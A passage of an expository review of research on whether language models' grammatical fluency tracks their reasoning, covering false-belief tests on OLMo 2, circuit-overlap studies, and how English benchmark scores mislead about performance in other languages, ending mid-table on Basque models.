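*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) compares BLiMP with a false-belief test. In one of the test's stories, Ed leaves his keys in the hall, and Seana moves them to the study without Ed seeing. The model must complete "Ed thinks the keys are in the…", and passes if it gives "hall" a higher probability than "study". In other versions Ed watches the move, so the right answer is "study". The test measures functional competence, because both answers are equally grammatical and the right one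 depends on what Ed saw.

The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 passed 80% on BLiMP within 25 billion tokens and stayed above it. It needed at least 300 billion tokens to stay above chance on the belief test, and its scores kept fluctuating after that. The difference between the thresholds strengthens the result, because the model had to be good at grammar to meet the first but only slightly better than chance on the belief test to meet the second.

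The model did not get much better than that. At the end of the main stage of training, when the story ended "Ed goes to get the keys from the…", it chose the right room only 4% of the time if Ed had missed the move, but every time if he had watched it. With this wording, the model almost always named the room where the keys really were, whatever Ed knew. With "Ed thinks", it was right 56% of the time if Ed had missed the move and 69% if he had watched it. Its average across the four conditions was 57%.

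The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 73%, but when Ed had watched the move, it too did worse with "thinks" (35% correct) than with "goes to get" (75%). Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that people mostly say "Ed thinks the keys are in the hall" when they doubt that the keys are there, so "thinks" is a cue that the belief is false. They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter model after further training to follow instructions. They took the average difference between its internal states on the "thinks" and "goes to get" versions, and added it while the model processed other "goes to get" stories. The model then did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones, as the explanation predicts. It seems to have learned a real pattern in how people use "think", then relied on it too heavily.

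A second study of the same 7-billion-parameter model, *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier, 2026), examined the text it generated from openings such as "Once upon" and "Alice was". The study used ten checkpoints, from 1 billion to about 4 trillion training tokens, and another model, trained on human judgements of more than 10,000 sentences, graded the grammar. The text became grammatically acceptable between about 5 and 13 billion tokens, around the time that BLiMP scores jumped. Gains on four other tests did not follow this pattern and generally came later: GSM8K (school maths problems), ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible next event) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, 2025) had found the same order, with formal competence developing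 before functional competence.

Together, the two studies suggest that between about 13 billion and 300 billion training tokens, OLMo 2 wrote grammatical sentences but could not reliably track a simple false belief. A checkpoint from that period is a fairly solid counterexample to the claim that a model that is good at language is also good at thought. It is imperfect because the grader marked sentences one at a time, and grammatical sentences can still form an incoherent paragraph.

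### Scores on unlike tests are not on one scale

Saldaña Ulloa compared grammatical and functional competence directly. The largest Pythia model in the study, with 1.4 billion parameters, scored 0.824 on the grammar benchmark BLiMP and averaged 0.757 across three functional tests, which covered physical common sense, keeping track of a situation, and spotting absurd statements. Saldaña Ulloa calls this pattern "form before meaning", but concedes that the gap is modest, that the situation questions follow templates written for the study, and that nobody measured how well people do on the functional tests as a whole.

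A gap of 0.067 between two different tests has no clear meaning, because each score depends on how hard the test items are. Easier absurdities might have raised the composite score above 0.824, and harder grammar items might have lowered the BLiMP score below 0.757.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier partly avoid this problem by comparing when scores rise instead of how high they get. To each test they fitted an S-shaped curve,

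y = y_min + (y_max − y_min) / (1 + exp(−β(x − x₀))),

where x is the logarithm of the number of training tokens, x₀ marks the middle of the rise and β its steepness. Stretching the scale of a test changes y_min and y_max but not x₀ or β. They also wrote minimal pairs for arithmetic (36 × 41 = 1476 against 36 × 41 = 1486) and for brackets, where one string closes every bracket properly and the other does not. All of these tests have the same format as BLiMP and the same 50% chance level, yet neither arithmetic nor brackets improved in step with grammar.

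But when a model passes a test also depends on how difficult the test is. The model learned to match brackets well before it learned English grammar, perhaps because it could spot mismatched adjacent brackets such as "{)", as Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier suggest. That order doesn't show that logic develops before language. A model will pass an easy enough reasoning test before a hard enough grammar test. So the training curves show that the abilities can develop at different times, but not that grammar always comes first.

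The best way to avoid the objection is to find models that match on one test and differ on the other, since that requires no common scale. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025) tested 23 models with between 135 million and 32 billion parameters. They measured, among other things, parametric knowledge, meaning facts that a model stored in training and must recall without seeing a text. SmolLM2-360M and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored almost the same on the grammar test BLiMP, 80.5% and 81.2%, but 24% and 58% on recalled facts.

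BLiMP scores barely changed with size, from 79% for the smallest model to 83% for the largest, which is about 240 times bigger. A few models in between did worse, including one with 6 billion parameters that scored 69%. The test may partly explain the small difference, since people score only 89% on it, which leaves models little room to improve. A harder test might still separate the large models from the small ones. Collado-Montañez and colleagues also report a broader measure of linguistic competence that rises more with size, but it includes judging whether one sentence follows from another, which is arguably reasoning.

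These results don't show that grammar and reasoning are unrelated. An OLMo 2 checkpoint that still fails BLiMP will usually fail at science questions too, so bad grammar is decent evidence of bad reasoning in these models, even where good grammar is poor evidence of good reasoning. The same training also improves both. Saldaña Ulloa tested the idea that a model could get better at predicting text without getting better at functional tasks, found no support for it, and withdrew the claim. The study measured prediction in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Across six sizes of Pythia, bits per byte had a correlation of −0.68 with the functional composite (p = 0.14), which means that the two skills tended to improve together. But with only six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction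 to reach the usual 0.05 threshold, so this result can't establish a link either.

### How to find a circuit

Two abilities can have different scores and still use the same mechanisms. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) investigated which mechanisms a model uses by looking for circuits. A circuit is a small part of a model that can do a given task almost as well as the whole model.

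The models they studied are transformers, which consist of many layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each word. The output of every component can feed into all the later ones, so a model is a network with a great many connections. Hanna and colleagues searched for the connections that matter to a task, in these steps:

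1. Give the model a clean input, "The keys on the cabinet", and measure how well it does. The score m is the probability of plural verbs such as "are" minus the probability of singular ones such as "is".
2. Give it a corrupted input, "The key on the cabinet", which calls for a singular verb. Save the signals on every connection, and call the new score m₀.
3. Estimate how much each connection matters by multiplying the change in its signal by the sensitivity of the score to that change. (Swapping the signals one connection at a time would be more accurate but far too slow.)
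4. Keep the connections with the largest effects, whether they help or hurt. Run the clean input again with the corrupted signals on all the other connections, and call this score m_C.

The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that it recovers:

F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀).

If m is 0.80, m₀ is −0.60 and m_C is 0.59, then F = 1.19 / 1.40 = 0.85. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reached 0.85 on each task, using 500 examples. The circuits were small, averaging 0.71% of a model's connections for subject-verb agreement and 3% for giving the colour of an object just described.

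The study covered ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. The five formal tasks were subject-verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she", using "ever" and "never" correctly, completing "Roses are a type of…", and giving the plural of an invented word such as "trult". The five functional tasks were working out who receives a bottle of water, which object is in a box and what colour something is, choosing an end year for a war that began in 1842, and naming a capital city.

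These functional tasks are very easy, and none is as hard as the kitten problem. The method works best when the answer is a single token and the model usually gets it right, which excludes most of what people mean by reasoning.

### Little overlap, but some shared ability

Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits in two ways. Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either:

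overlap = |C₁ ∩ C₂| / |C₁ ∪ C₂|.

Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number of distinct connections in the two combined, so two circuits of 100 connections each that share 26 have an overlap of 26 / 174, or 0.15. Cross-task faithfulness is the share of a model's performance on one task that the circuit for another task recovers. If the models had a single grammar network like the language network in the brain, formal circuits should overlap a lot with each other and very little with functional ones, and the circuit for one formal task should also be able to do the others.

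| Tasks compared | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal with formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Functional with functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Formal with functional | 0.11 | 0.01 one way, 0.05 the other |

The overlaps between circuits give no sign of a single grammar network. Two formal circuits overlap only slightly more than a formal circuit and a functional one do. All of these overlaps are above chance, since two random circuits with 1% of the connections each would have an overlap of about 0.005. But they are low compared with the overlap of 0.43 that the study found between two nearly identical tasks, naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country.

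Much of the overlap comes from the MLPs. Every MLP in a model was part of every circuit, and Hanna and colleagues call these MLPs a backbone that runs through all the layers. Leaving the MLPs out of the comparison cut the circuits to half their size or less, but the median overlap between tasks fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. In Llama, the circuit for sums such as "25 + 3 =" was about as similar to the formal circuits as the functional circuits were, so formal and functional circuits do not overlap merely because both kinds of task are in English.

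Cross-task faithfulness gives a different result. Formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and functional circuits did better on functional tasks. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one group, separate from the functional tasks. The split was clearer when they repeated the analysis with whole components and with single neurons.

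The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally, while cross-task faithfulness gives more weight to connections that matter more. Two grammar circuits could share a few crucial connections and differ in hundreds of minor ones. Hanna and colleagues consider both measures valid, but the second seems more relevant to the question of shared ability. Still, a cross-task faithfulness of 0.11 is low. A typical formal circuit recovers about a ninth of the model's performance on another formal task, far less than a general-purpose grammar module would.

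The task about roses is hard to classify. Hanna and colleagues count it as formal, and it grouped with the grammar tasks on cross-task faithfulness, but on overlap it grouped with the functional tasks about boxes, colours and bottles.

Other researchers have claimed a clearer match with the brain. According to *New preprint* (2025), a notice from the Swiss university EPFL, its researchers analysed 18 language models and found units resembling the brain's networks for language, for understanding other minds and for difficult tasks in general. They located the language units as brain researchers do, by comparing responses to sentences and to made-up words, and then set those units to zero to see what the model could no longer do.

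Hanna and colleagues think this method could mislead. Some neurons in a language model have values up to 20 times larger than others in their layer. These neurons tend to show large differences between any two kinds of input, and changing them can break the model. Setting the "language units" to zero might therefore impair language only because it impairs the model as a whole. This is a plausible explanation of the result, but testing it would require repeating the experiment without the outlying neurons.

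### Will models develop separate modules?

Mahowald and colleagues name two ways a model could get the separate machinery they predict. Architectural modularity means engineers build the parts separately and connect them, for instance by having a language model pass arithmetic to a calculator. Emergent modularity means engineers train one model and its parts specialise on their own, as attention heads do to some extent.

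The circuit study gives only modest support to emergent modularity. Formal and functional skills have partly separated in these models without anyone planning it, but the formal skills have not formed a single network as they have in the brain. A model may instead have many small, fairly specialised grammar mechanisms that have more in common with each other than with the mechanisms for facts or for following a story.

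It is also unclear whether separation helps. Hanna and colleagues point out that if models already have separate machinery and still struggle with functional tasks, then separation is not enough, but their results are too mixed to settle this. They also studied only models without later training to follow instructions or to reason, and none above 8 billion parameters, because the method needs too much memory and computing power. Their results therefore don't show whether the models that now prove open theorems have become more modular. Those models' success doesn't show this either, since a system without modules could in principle do the same.

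Architectural modularity is easier to arrange. Collado-Montañez and colleagues propose using small models that are good at language and retrieve facts from elsewhere. In support, they report that scores on questions about a supplied text stop improving beyond a certain model size. One of their five tests exaggerates this plateau, because the Qwen2.5 models' scores on it fall from 40% to 14% as model size increases. On the other four, Qwen2.5 averages 64% with half a billion parameters, 83% with 7 billion and 84% with 32 billion, so scores do level off, but only from a moderate size. The smallest of these models scores 82% on BLiMP and the largest 83%, so the smallest is nearly as good at grammar but still much worse at using what it reads.

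## How English benchmark scores mislead about other languages

The tests that separated grammar from reasoning in OLMo 2 and Pythia were all in English. People who read about a model's benchmark scores (a benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models) often want to know how well it will do in another language. It is tempting to argue like this:

1. The model scores 95% on a test in English.
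2. It writes fluent Greek.
3. So it would score about 95% on the same test in Greek.

The English score is evidence of knowledge and reasoning, at least when the questions are in English, and the fluent Greek is evidence of formal competence in Greek. To infer a Greek score from these, we must also assume that whatever a model can do in one language, it can do in any other language it writes fluently.

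That premise is nearly true for people. An engineer who moves from Leeds to Athens and learns good Greek doesn't have to learn engineering again. But the engineer learned to write Greek largely by understanding it, whereas a model might learn which Greek words tend to follow which without learning to connect a Greek exam question to what it picked up from English textbooks. The same parameters handle both languages, so the connection may well form, and in some models it clearly has. But fluent Greek doesn't show whether it has formed in a particular model.

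### Which languages get tested

A model's ability in Greek has to be tested in Greek, and for many languages such testing is rare. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, reviewed 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 that presented benchmarks in languages other than English. Although they excluded English-only benchmarks, English was still the most frequent language, with nearly 1,000 appearances. Chinese, Spanish, French and German also ranked high, and low-resource languages were much rarer. Wu and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which models do badly in low-resource languages, so researchers concentrate on languages where progress is easier to show, and the gap widens.

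The count for English is less of a problem than it seems, since a benchmark that compares Swahili with English has to include English. A bigger problem for checking the inference is that 61.4% of the benchmarks consist of material originally written in the language they test. Such a benchmark can measure how well a model does in Korean, but not whether it does worse in Korean than in English, because an English test with different questions may be easier or harder. Only 13.2% of the benchmarks use human translations, which are the most reliable way to ask the same questions in several languages.

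The Swahili version of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, reports near the top that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems written in English. This score doesn't show how well the model would do on the same problems in Swahili, but readers could easily assume it does because they see it in a Swahili text.

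Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 acknowledges that output quality varies by language, but its section on multilingual performance gives only averages, including 94.0% over the 42 languages of a test called Global-MMLU. An average can hide a much lower score in one language. If 41 languages scored 95%, the remaining one could score 53% and the average would still be 94%.

Anthropic has published more detail about its newer models. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, lists Global-MMLU results for 15 of the 42 languages, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. These are four of them, for the company's strongest public model and its smallest current one:

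| Language | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| Hindi | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| Swahili | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 87.0% |

Fable 5.2's English scores predict its performance quite well in all four languages. Haiku 5.5's English scores predict its performance in Spanish but not in Yoruba, a language of Nigeria and its neighbours. So how well the same English test predicts performance in Yoruba can differ between models, even models from the same company.

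Reporting scores as percentages of the English score also makes gaps look smaller than they would to a user. If Haiku 5.5 gets 90% right in English, a relative score of 87% in Yoruba would mean it gets 78.3% right (0.87 × 90%). Its error rate would more than double, from 10% to 21.7%. The 27 languages missing from the table include Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Somali and Shona, which might have some of the larger gaps.

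Results for Yoruba used to be much worse. In the October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, Claude Opus 4 reached 78.9% of its English score in Yoruba and Claude Haiku 3.5 only 46.1%. As late as June 2026, the best Yoruba figure listed there was 80.3%. Better models probably don't account for the whole jump to 98.5%, because Anthropic also switched to a different set of translated questions. But anyone who relied on English scores in 2025 would have badly overestimated how well these models did in Yoruba.

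### How parallel benchmarks work

Global-MMLU is a parallel benchmark, which means it asks the same questions in several languages. If a model scores 90% in English and 70% in Yoruba, the gap can't simply be due to a harder set of questions in Yoruba. Parallel benchmarks are therefore the natural way to test whether a model's English scores predict its scores in other languages.

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) is built from MMLU, a widely used English collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is based on a harder version of MMLU, with more questions that require reasoning and ten possible answers per question instead of four. *PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains mathematics problems at four levels, from school exercises to olympiad and research-level questions.

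| Benchmark | Languages | Questions per language | Who or what translated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global-MMLU | 42 | about 14,000 | Professionals, volunteers or software, depending on the language |
| MMLU-ProX | 29 | 11,829 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, with checks by other models and by people |
| PolyMath | 18 | 500 | GPT-4o, with corrections by people |

People had to correct GPT-4o's draft translations for PolyMath. On the two hardest levels, they found errors that affected the meaning, such as a mistranslated term or a damaged formula, in 20% of the Swahili drafts and less than 2% of the French ones. If Wang and colleagues had used the drafts uncorrected, a model that could solve 80% of the sound problems in either language but none of the damaged ones would have scored about 79% in French and 64% in Swahili. The 15-point gap would have looked like weak reasoning in Swahili. Translation errors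 are worst in the languages in which models are likely to be weakest anyway, so they tend to exaggerate gaps that are partly real.

### Questions about one culture

Even a perfect translation of a question about American law still tests knowledge of American law. Singh and colleagues had 200 professional and volunteer annotators review 2,850 MMLU questions, and the annotators marked 28% as requiring knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that depended on geography, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe, and of those that depended on Western culture, 73.9% required knowledge of the United States. A Yoruba speaker would probably not ask a chatbot many of these questions, so a model's score on them is a poor guide to how useful it is in Yoruba.

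Model rankings also shifted more on the culture-bound questions. Compared with their order on the whole annotated sample, the 14 models that Singh and colleagues tested changed rank 5.7 times on average when only the culture-bound questions counted, and 3.4 times when only the others did. Part of this difference may be chance, because there were about 790 culture-bound questions and 2,060 others, and rankings based on fewer questions vary more. The two groups also cover different subjects. Over half of the culture-bound questions come from the humanities and only 3% from science and mathematics, so a model that is weak at history would fall in the culture-bound ranking no matter which culture's history was tested.

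*Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) describes two remedies. Researchers can label culture-bound questions and score them separately, as Singh and colleagues did, or they can build new tests from local exams.

Wu and colleagues offer evidence that local questions are better than translated ones. They ranked 30 models by their benchmark scores and compared the rankings with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. In Chinese, a benchmark made of real Chinese exam questions had a correlation of 0.68 with the votes, compared with 0.47 for MMLU translated by software and 0.49 for MMLU translated by people. They conclude that translating English benchmarks is not enough.

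But their own results suggest that translation isn't the main problem. MGSM, a set of school maths problems that also began in English, had a correlation of 0.86 with the Chinese votes, the highest of all. Arithmetic is the same in every country, but exam questions about American history are less relevant elsewhere. Votes are also an imperfect standard, because a user who can't check an answer may vote for the better-written one. The votes would then partly reflect the same confusion of fluency with thought that the benchmarks are supposed to avoid.

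### Averages, odd scores and ceilings

MMLU-ProX shows that a model's average score can be far from its score in a particular language. In reasoning mode, Qwen3-235B averaged 74.9% across the benchmark's 29 languages. It scored 80.7% in English and 80.9% in Italian, but 49.3% in Yoruba, 46.4% in Zulu and 36.9% in Wolof. These results are from 2025, and newer models may have closed much of the gap.

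Translation quality probably explains a little of the Wolof score. Professional translators rated samples from 15 of the languages and gave the Wolof questions 4.14 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 4.70 for the Chinese. But 4.14 is still a good rating, so translation quality is unlikely to explain most of the 44-point gap.

Some of the low scores can't be measuring reasoning. The small model InternLM3-8B scored 0.0% in Czech, but 28.9% in Serbian and 26.1% in Russian. Random guessing among ten options would score about 10%, so getting nothing right in thousands of attempts must have another cause. Most likely, the model gave its answers in a form that the marking program couldn't read. A milder version of the same fault might explain why GPT-4o scored lower in English (59.9%) than in German (69.6%). Xuan and colleagues attribute low scores in African languages to the limits of current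 models. That is surely right for many of them, but scores below 10%, such as InternLM3-8B's 0.6% in Wolof, shouldn't be explained this way until someone has checked the actual answers.

A test can also be too easy to reveal a gap between languages, as BLiMP may be for large models, or too hard. Fable 5.1's 94.0% on Global-MMLU leaves little room for scores to differ between languages, and Wu and colleagues point out that MMLU contains many errors, so even a perfect model would score below 100%. Kang and colleagues left PolyMath's top level out of their study of language gaps in reasoning models because the models scored so poorly in every language that the differences meant nothing.

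Wang and colleagues combine PolyMath's four levels into one score, in which each level counts twice as much as the one below it. If a₁ is accuracy on the easiest level and a₄ on the hardest, the score is

(a₁ + 2a₂ + 4a₃ + 8a₄) / 15.

This weighting makes sense for ranking strong models, the best of which scored 54.6 in 2025. It works poorly for finding language gaps in weak models, because more than half of the score comes from the top level, where they fail in every language. The 67-point gap between Qwen3-4B's English and Swahili results on the easiest level takes only 4.5 points off its overall Swahili score.

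### School questions in 43 languages

*mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, June 2026) avoids several of these problems. It uses 25 multiple-choice questions, 11 in mathematics and 14 in reading, from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. Because PISA compares school systems, its organisers take great care to make each question equally hard in every language. Official human translations make the questions available in 43 languages, counting the English and French originals.

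Sapenov and Savelka gave the questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from November 2025, five times in each language. With the models set to reason at length, Claude averaged 96.6% and GPT 95.7%. The table shows some of the languages:

| Language | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100.0% | 96.8% |
| German | 96.8% | 100.0% |
| Georgian | 100.0% | 99.2% |
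| Basque | 96.8% | 96.0% |
| Kazakh | 93.6% | 92.8% |
| Italian | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Greek | 88.0% | 90.4% |

Anyone who inferred Claude's Greek score from its fluent Greek and perfect English score would have overestimated it by 12 points. Each of the 25 questions is worth 4 points, so three questions that Claude always missed in Greek would be enough to produce this gap. If language made no difference, each of those three would have been as likely to go wrong in English as in Greek, and all three would have gone wrong in Greek one time in eight. With 42 other languages to compare with English, a few gaps like this should appear by chance. GPT scored 3.2 points higher in German than in English, a difference of less than one question.

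If a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same question, running each of the 25 questions five times provides little more information than running each once. Across all the effort settings, Claude got more than 99% right on the 16 easier questions and 80% on the nine hardest, so almost all of the differences between languages come from those nine.

Luck may not fully explain the low Greek scores. Greek was Claude's worst language and tied for GPT's worst, and models from two companies are unlikely to do badly in the same language by chance. Both models might be weak in Greek, or one of the official Greek questions might be harder or more ambiguous than the original. The Italian scores make the second explanation more plausible, because both models did worse in Italian than in Basque or Georgian, although the web has vastly more Italian. Checking would require reading the questions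 that both models got wrong.

With reasoning switched off, GPT averaged 78.9%, which left plenty of room for English to score higher, but its English score was 76.8%, slightly below average. This suggests that easy questions aren't the only reason the languages score so close together. A more serious worry is that the questions are public, so either model may have seen them in training, with the answers. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that a model that has seen a test in one language can do better on it in another, so some of the even performance could be memory.

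Sapenov and Savelka also ran the questions through Google Translate. Claude scored 97.4% and GPT 96.1% on these versions, no worse than on the official ones, and the researchers suggest that good machine translation may often be adequate for such tests. That is reasonable for these languages and for questions at this level, but extending it to Swahili would be risky, because Wang and colleagues had to correct many of GPT-4o's Swahili drafts.

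A model can score similarly in two languages but cost much more to use in one of them. Companies charge by the token, and models split text in some languages into many more tokens than in others. Claude used 2.71 times as many tokens to read the questions in Thai as in English and about twice as many to answer them. Over all the settings, Thai cost 2.22 times as much as English and accuracy was 5.1 points lower, so a Thai company relying on English results would misjudge its bill more than the model's accuracy.

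### Kazakh questions with Russian reasoning

The reasoning behind these scores was not always in the language of the question, or even in English. In one of the reading questions, someone on an online forum asks whether it is safe to give aspirin to a chicken, and the model has to decide which of five replies are relevant. Given the same Kazakh prompt twice, Claude went through the replies in Russian in one run and in Kazakh in the other, and gave identical answers. On a different Kazakh question, about a professor's fieldwork, it worked in English in one run and in Kazakh in another.

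Sapenov and Savelka noticed the Russian only because one of them knows both languages, and they suspect that similar switches go unnoticed elsewhere. Their few hand-picked examples don't show how often this happens or whether it affects accuracy, but they make it harder to say what a Kazakh score measures. Claude's 93.6% shows that it can get from a Kazakh question to the right answer, possibly by way of Russian. That may be good enough for a user who only needs the answer, but it doesn't show whether the model can reason in Kazakh.

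### How far the results reach

The gap is small when strong models answer school-level questions in languages with official PISA translations. Claude's average over all 43 languages was 3.4 points below its English score, and GPT's was 1.1 points below. Even in Basque, which makes up a tiny share of the web's text, Claude came within 3.2 points of its English score and GPT within one point. Someone who assumed that these models would do about as well on school questions in Danish or Turkish as in English would have been right, though for a bad reason.

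The list of languages largely reflects which countries take part in PISA and publish their translations. It includes Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, whose speakers understand each other easily, and both written forms of Norwegian. It has no language from South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa, so Hindi, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba are missing. Xuan and colleagues found many of the largest gaps in languages from those regions, and Haiku 5.5 still falls short in them.

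Like Qwen3-4B's Swahili scores, these results don't come with grades for the model's prose. Global-MMLU, MMLU-ProX and the PISA questions are multiple choice, so a model can answer a Yoruba question without writing any Yoruba. Wu and colleagues found that two thirds of the papers they surveyed covered only tasks of this general kind, in which the model chooses an answer or a label instead of writing text.

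## Models that write a language well but reason or know less in it

Showing that a model is fluent in a language but reasons poorly in it requires measuring both abilities. But until recently, minimal-pair tests of grammar existed only for English and a few other languages, most of them high-resource.

### A grammar test for 101 languages

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) contains 128,321 minimal pairs in 101 languages. They were generated automatically from Universal Dependencies, a collection of real sentences in which annotators have marked each word's part of speech, its grammatical features and the word it depends on. A program finds a verb and its subject noun, as in "The boy walks", then uses a database of verb forms to swap in one that doesn't agree, which gives "The boy walk". All the pairs test subject-verb agreement in number, person or gender.

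The swap only works if the new sentence is wrong. In Turkish, "Oğlanlar yürüyorlar", with a plural verb, and "Oğlanlar yürüyor", with a singular verb, are both correct ways to say that the boys are walking. To catch such cases, Jumelet and colleagues counted how often subjects and verbs agree in the annotated sentences. When a plural subject comes before its verb, the verb is plural 99% of the time in Dutch but singular 84% of the time in Turkish. A model that knew Turkish well would prefer the singular verb, and the test would mark it wrong. So the researchers dropped the Turkish pairs with plural subjects and kept those with singular subjects, which nearly always take a singular verb.

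They discarded a type of pair only when the counts showed that agreement was clearly too rare. For 14 of the 101 languages, the counts could not confirm any agreement rule, so some pairs in small languages may be faulty.

Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 openly available models. The table gives the accuracy of three large ones before and after post-training, which trains a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. "Low" covers the 60% of languages with the least text in Common Crawl, "high" the 10% with the most, and "mid" the rest.

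| Model | Low | Mid | High | English | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, before | 78.3% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 98.6% | 90.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, after | 73.1% | 92.3% | 94.4% | 96.0% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, before | 81.1% | 93.9% | 97.8% | 99.0% | 90.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, after | 80.3% | 93.1% | 96.9% | 98.3% | 89.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B, before | 74.4% | 84.6% | 92.5% | 99.5% | 82.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B, after | 72.5% | 83.6% | 91.9% | 99.1% | 81.5% |

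OLMo 2 is nearly perfect on English grammar but gets a quarter of the pairs wrong in low-resource languages, so a model's English grammar is a poor guide to its grammar in other languages.

All three models got worse after post-training, and across all 42 models, post-training lowered scores by 3.3 points after adjusting for size and model family. Developers post-train models to make them more useful, so a model may well get worse at a language's grammar while getting better at answering questions in that language, but Jumelet and colleagues measured only grammar. Post-training also uses text formatted as conversation, which might put a model at a disadvantage on bare sentences, although trying different conversation formats with Gemma 3 didn't improve its scores.

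The damage seems to depend on the training method. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) graded the Norwegian that a model wrote. The model's fluency clearly fell during training on translated text, but stayed at around 93% under reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own answers.

### Grammar scores and word counts

A model can pass some minimal pairs without knowing much grammar. Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) made 12,866 pairs in 33 languages for *BLiMPPI*, built around words like "anymore" and "ever", which usually need a negative. "She does not drink milk anymore" is fine, but "She drinks milk anymore" is not. For comparison, they ran a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four using counts of word sequences in a body of text. Counting can work for the sentence about milk, because "not" is close to "anymore". It doesn't help with "No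 guest who arrived after the speeches had finished ever got any cake", because "no" is more than four words before "ever".

The 5-gram model chose correctly 63% of the time. Twelve multilingual language models averaged 94.5% on the pairs the 5-gram model got right and 87.7% on those it got wrong. The 5-gram model's choices predicted the multilingual models' mistakes better than anything else Güven and colleagues measured.

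This is a reason to be suspicious of grammar scores, but mainly those of small models. The gap was 13.1 points for the smallest Gemma 3 and only 2.8 for the largest. A model that only counted the same sequences would make all the same mistakes as the 5-gram model, so even the small models must have learned something more.

### Small models with grammar and little else

In *Goldfish*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) trained separate small models for 350 languages, each on at most about a gigabyte of text in that language alone. Given the words "Goldfish are", the largest English model continued "a species of fish that are found in the sea". The grammar is acceptable, but the claim is false because goldfish live in fresh water.

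The table compares the Goldfish models with some larger multilingual ones. Each score is an average over the languages that the test covers.

| Test | Guessing | Goldfish (124M parameters) | Gemma 3 (1B) | Llama 3.2 (1B) | XGLM (1.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (MultiBLiMP) | 50% | 78.8% | 78.0% | 77.4% | 62.7% |
| Reading questions | 25% | 28.2% | 22.7% | 28.9% | 28.2% |
| Everyday cause and effect | 50% | 55.1% | 59.7% | 55.9% | 57.6% |
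| Story endings | 50% | 52.3% | 58.5% | 55.1% | 56.2% |

The Goldfish models did as well on grammar as models with eight times as many parameters, but scored close to chance on everything else. They are good examples of grammar without measurable reasoning. They don't show a trade-off between the two, because every small model in the comparison reasoned poorly. Chang and colleagues conclude that these reasoning tests don't suit models of this size. The reading scores support this conclusion. Two Gemma 3 models of different sizes both scored exactly 22.7%, which is below chance and suggests that both gave much the same answer to every question.

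Some results hint that one model can be better than another at writing a language but worse at reasoning in it. XGLM was 16 points worse than Goldfish at grammar but 4 points better at story endings, although the story test covers only ten languages. In Jumelet and colleagues' tests, a Goldfish model was significantly better at agreement than every multilingual model, including Llama 3 70B, in 14 languages. Llama is almost certainly the better reasoner in most of those languages, but the study didn't test that.

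An even smaller model shows that a high score for agreement can be weak evidence that a model writes a language well. In *BabyBabelLM*, Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2025) trained a Basque model with 17 million parameters on about 8 million words. It passed 94.5% of MultiBLiMP's Basque pairs but only 65.3% in a harder test of Basque verbs, which can agree with their objects as well as their subjects. On reading questions and story endings, it did no better than guessing. The model showed no measurable ability to reason in Basque, but it is doubtful that it writes good Basque either.

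### Latxa and GPT-4 Turbo

A better candidate is Latxa, a family of Basque models that Etxaniz and colleagues released in 2024. They built it by further training Llama 2, Meta's mostly English model, on 1.2 billion words of Basque. They compared it with GPT-4 Turbo, then the leading commercial model for Basque, on questions originally written in Basque rather than translated from English.

| Basque test | Llama 2 70B | Latxa 70B | GPT-4 Turbo |
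|---|---|---|---|
| Language proficiency exams | 24.2% | 60.7% | 56.7% |
| Reading long passages | 27.8% | 50.6% | 75.9% |
| Public-service exams | 33.1% | 51.9% | 70.2% |
| Trivia: language and literature | 35.2% | 70.3% | 66.9% |
| Trivia: maths and computing | 37.0% | 46.6% | 84.7% |

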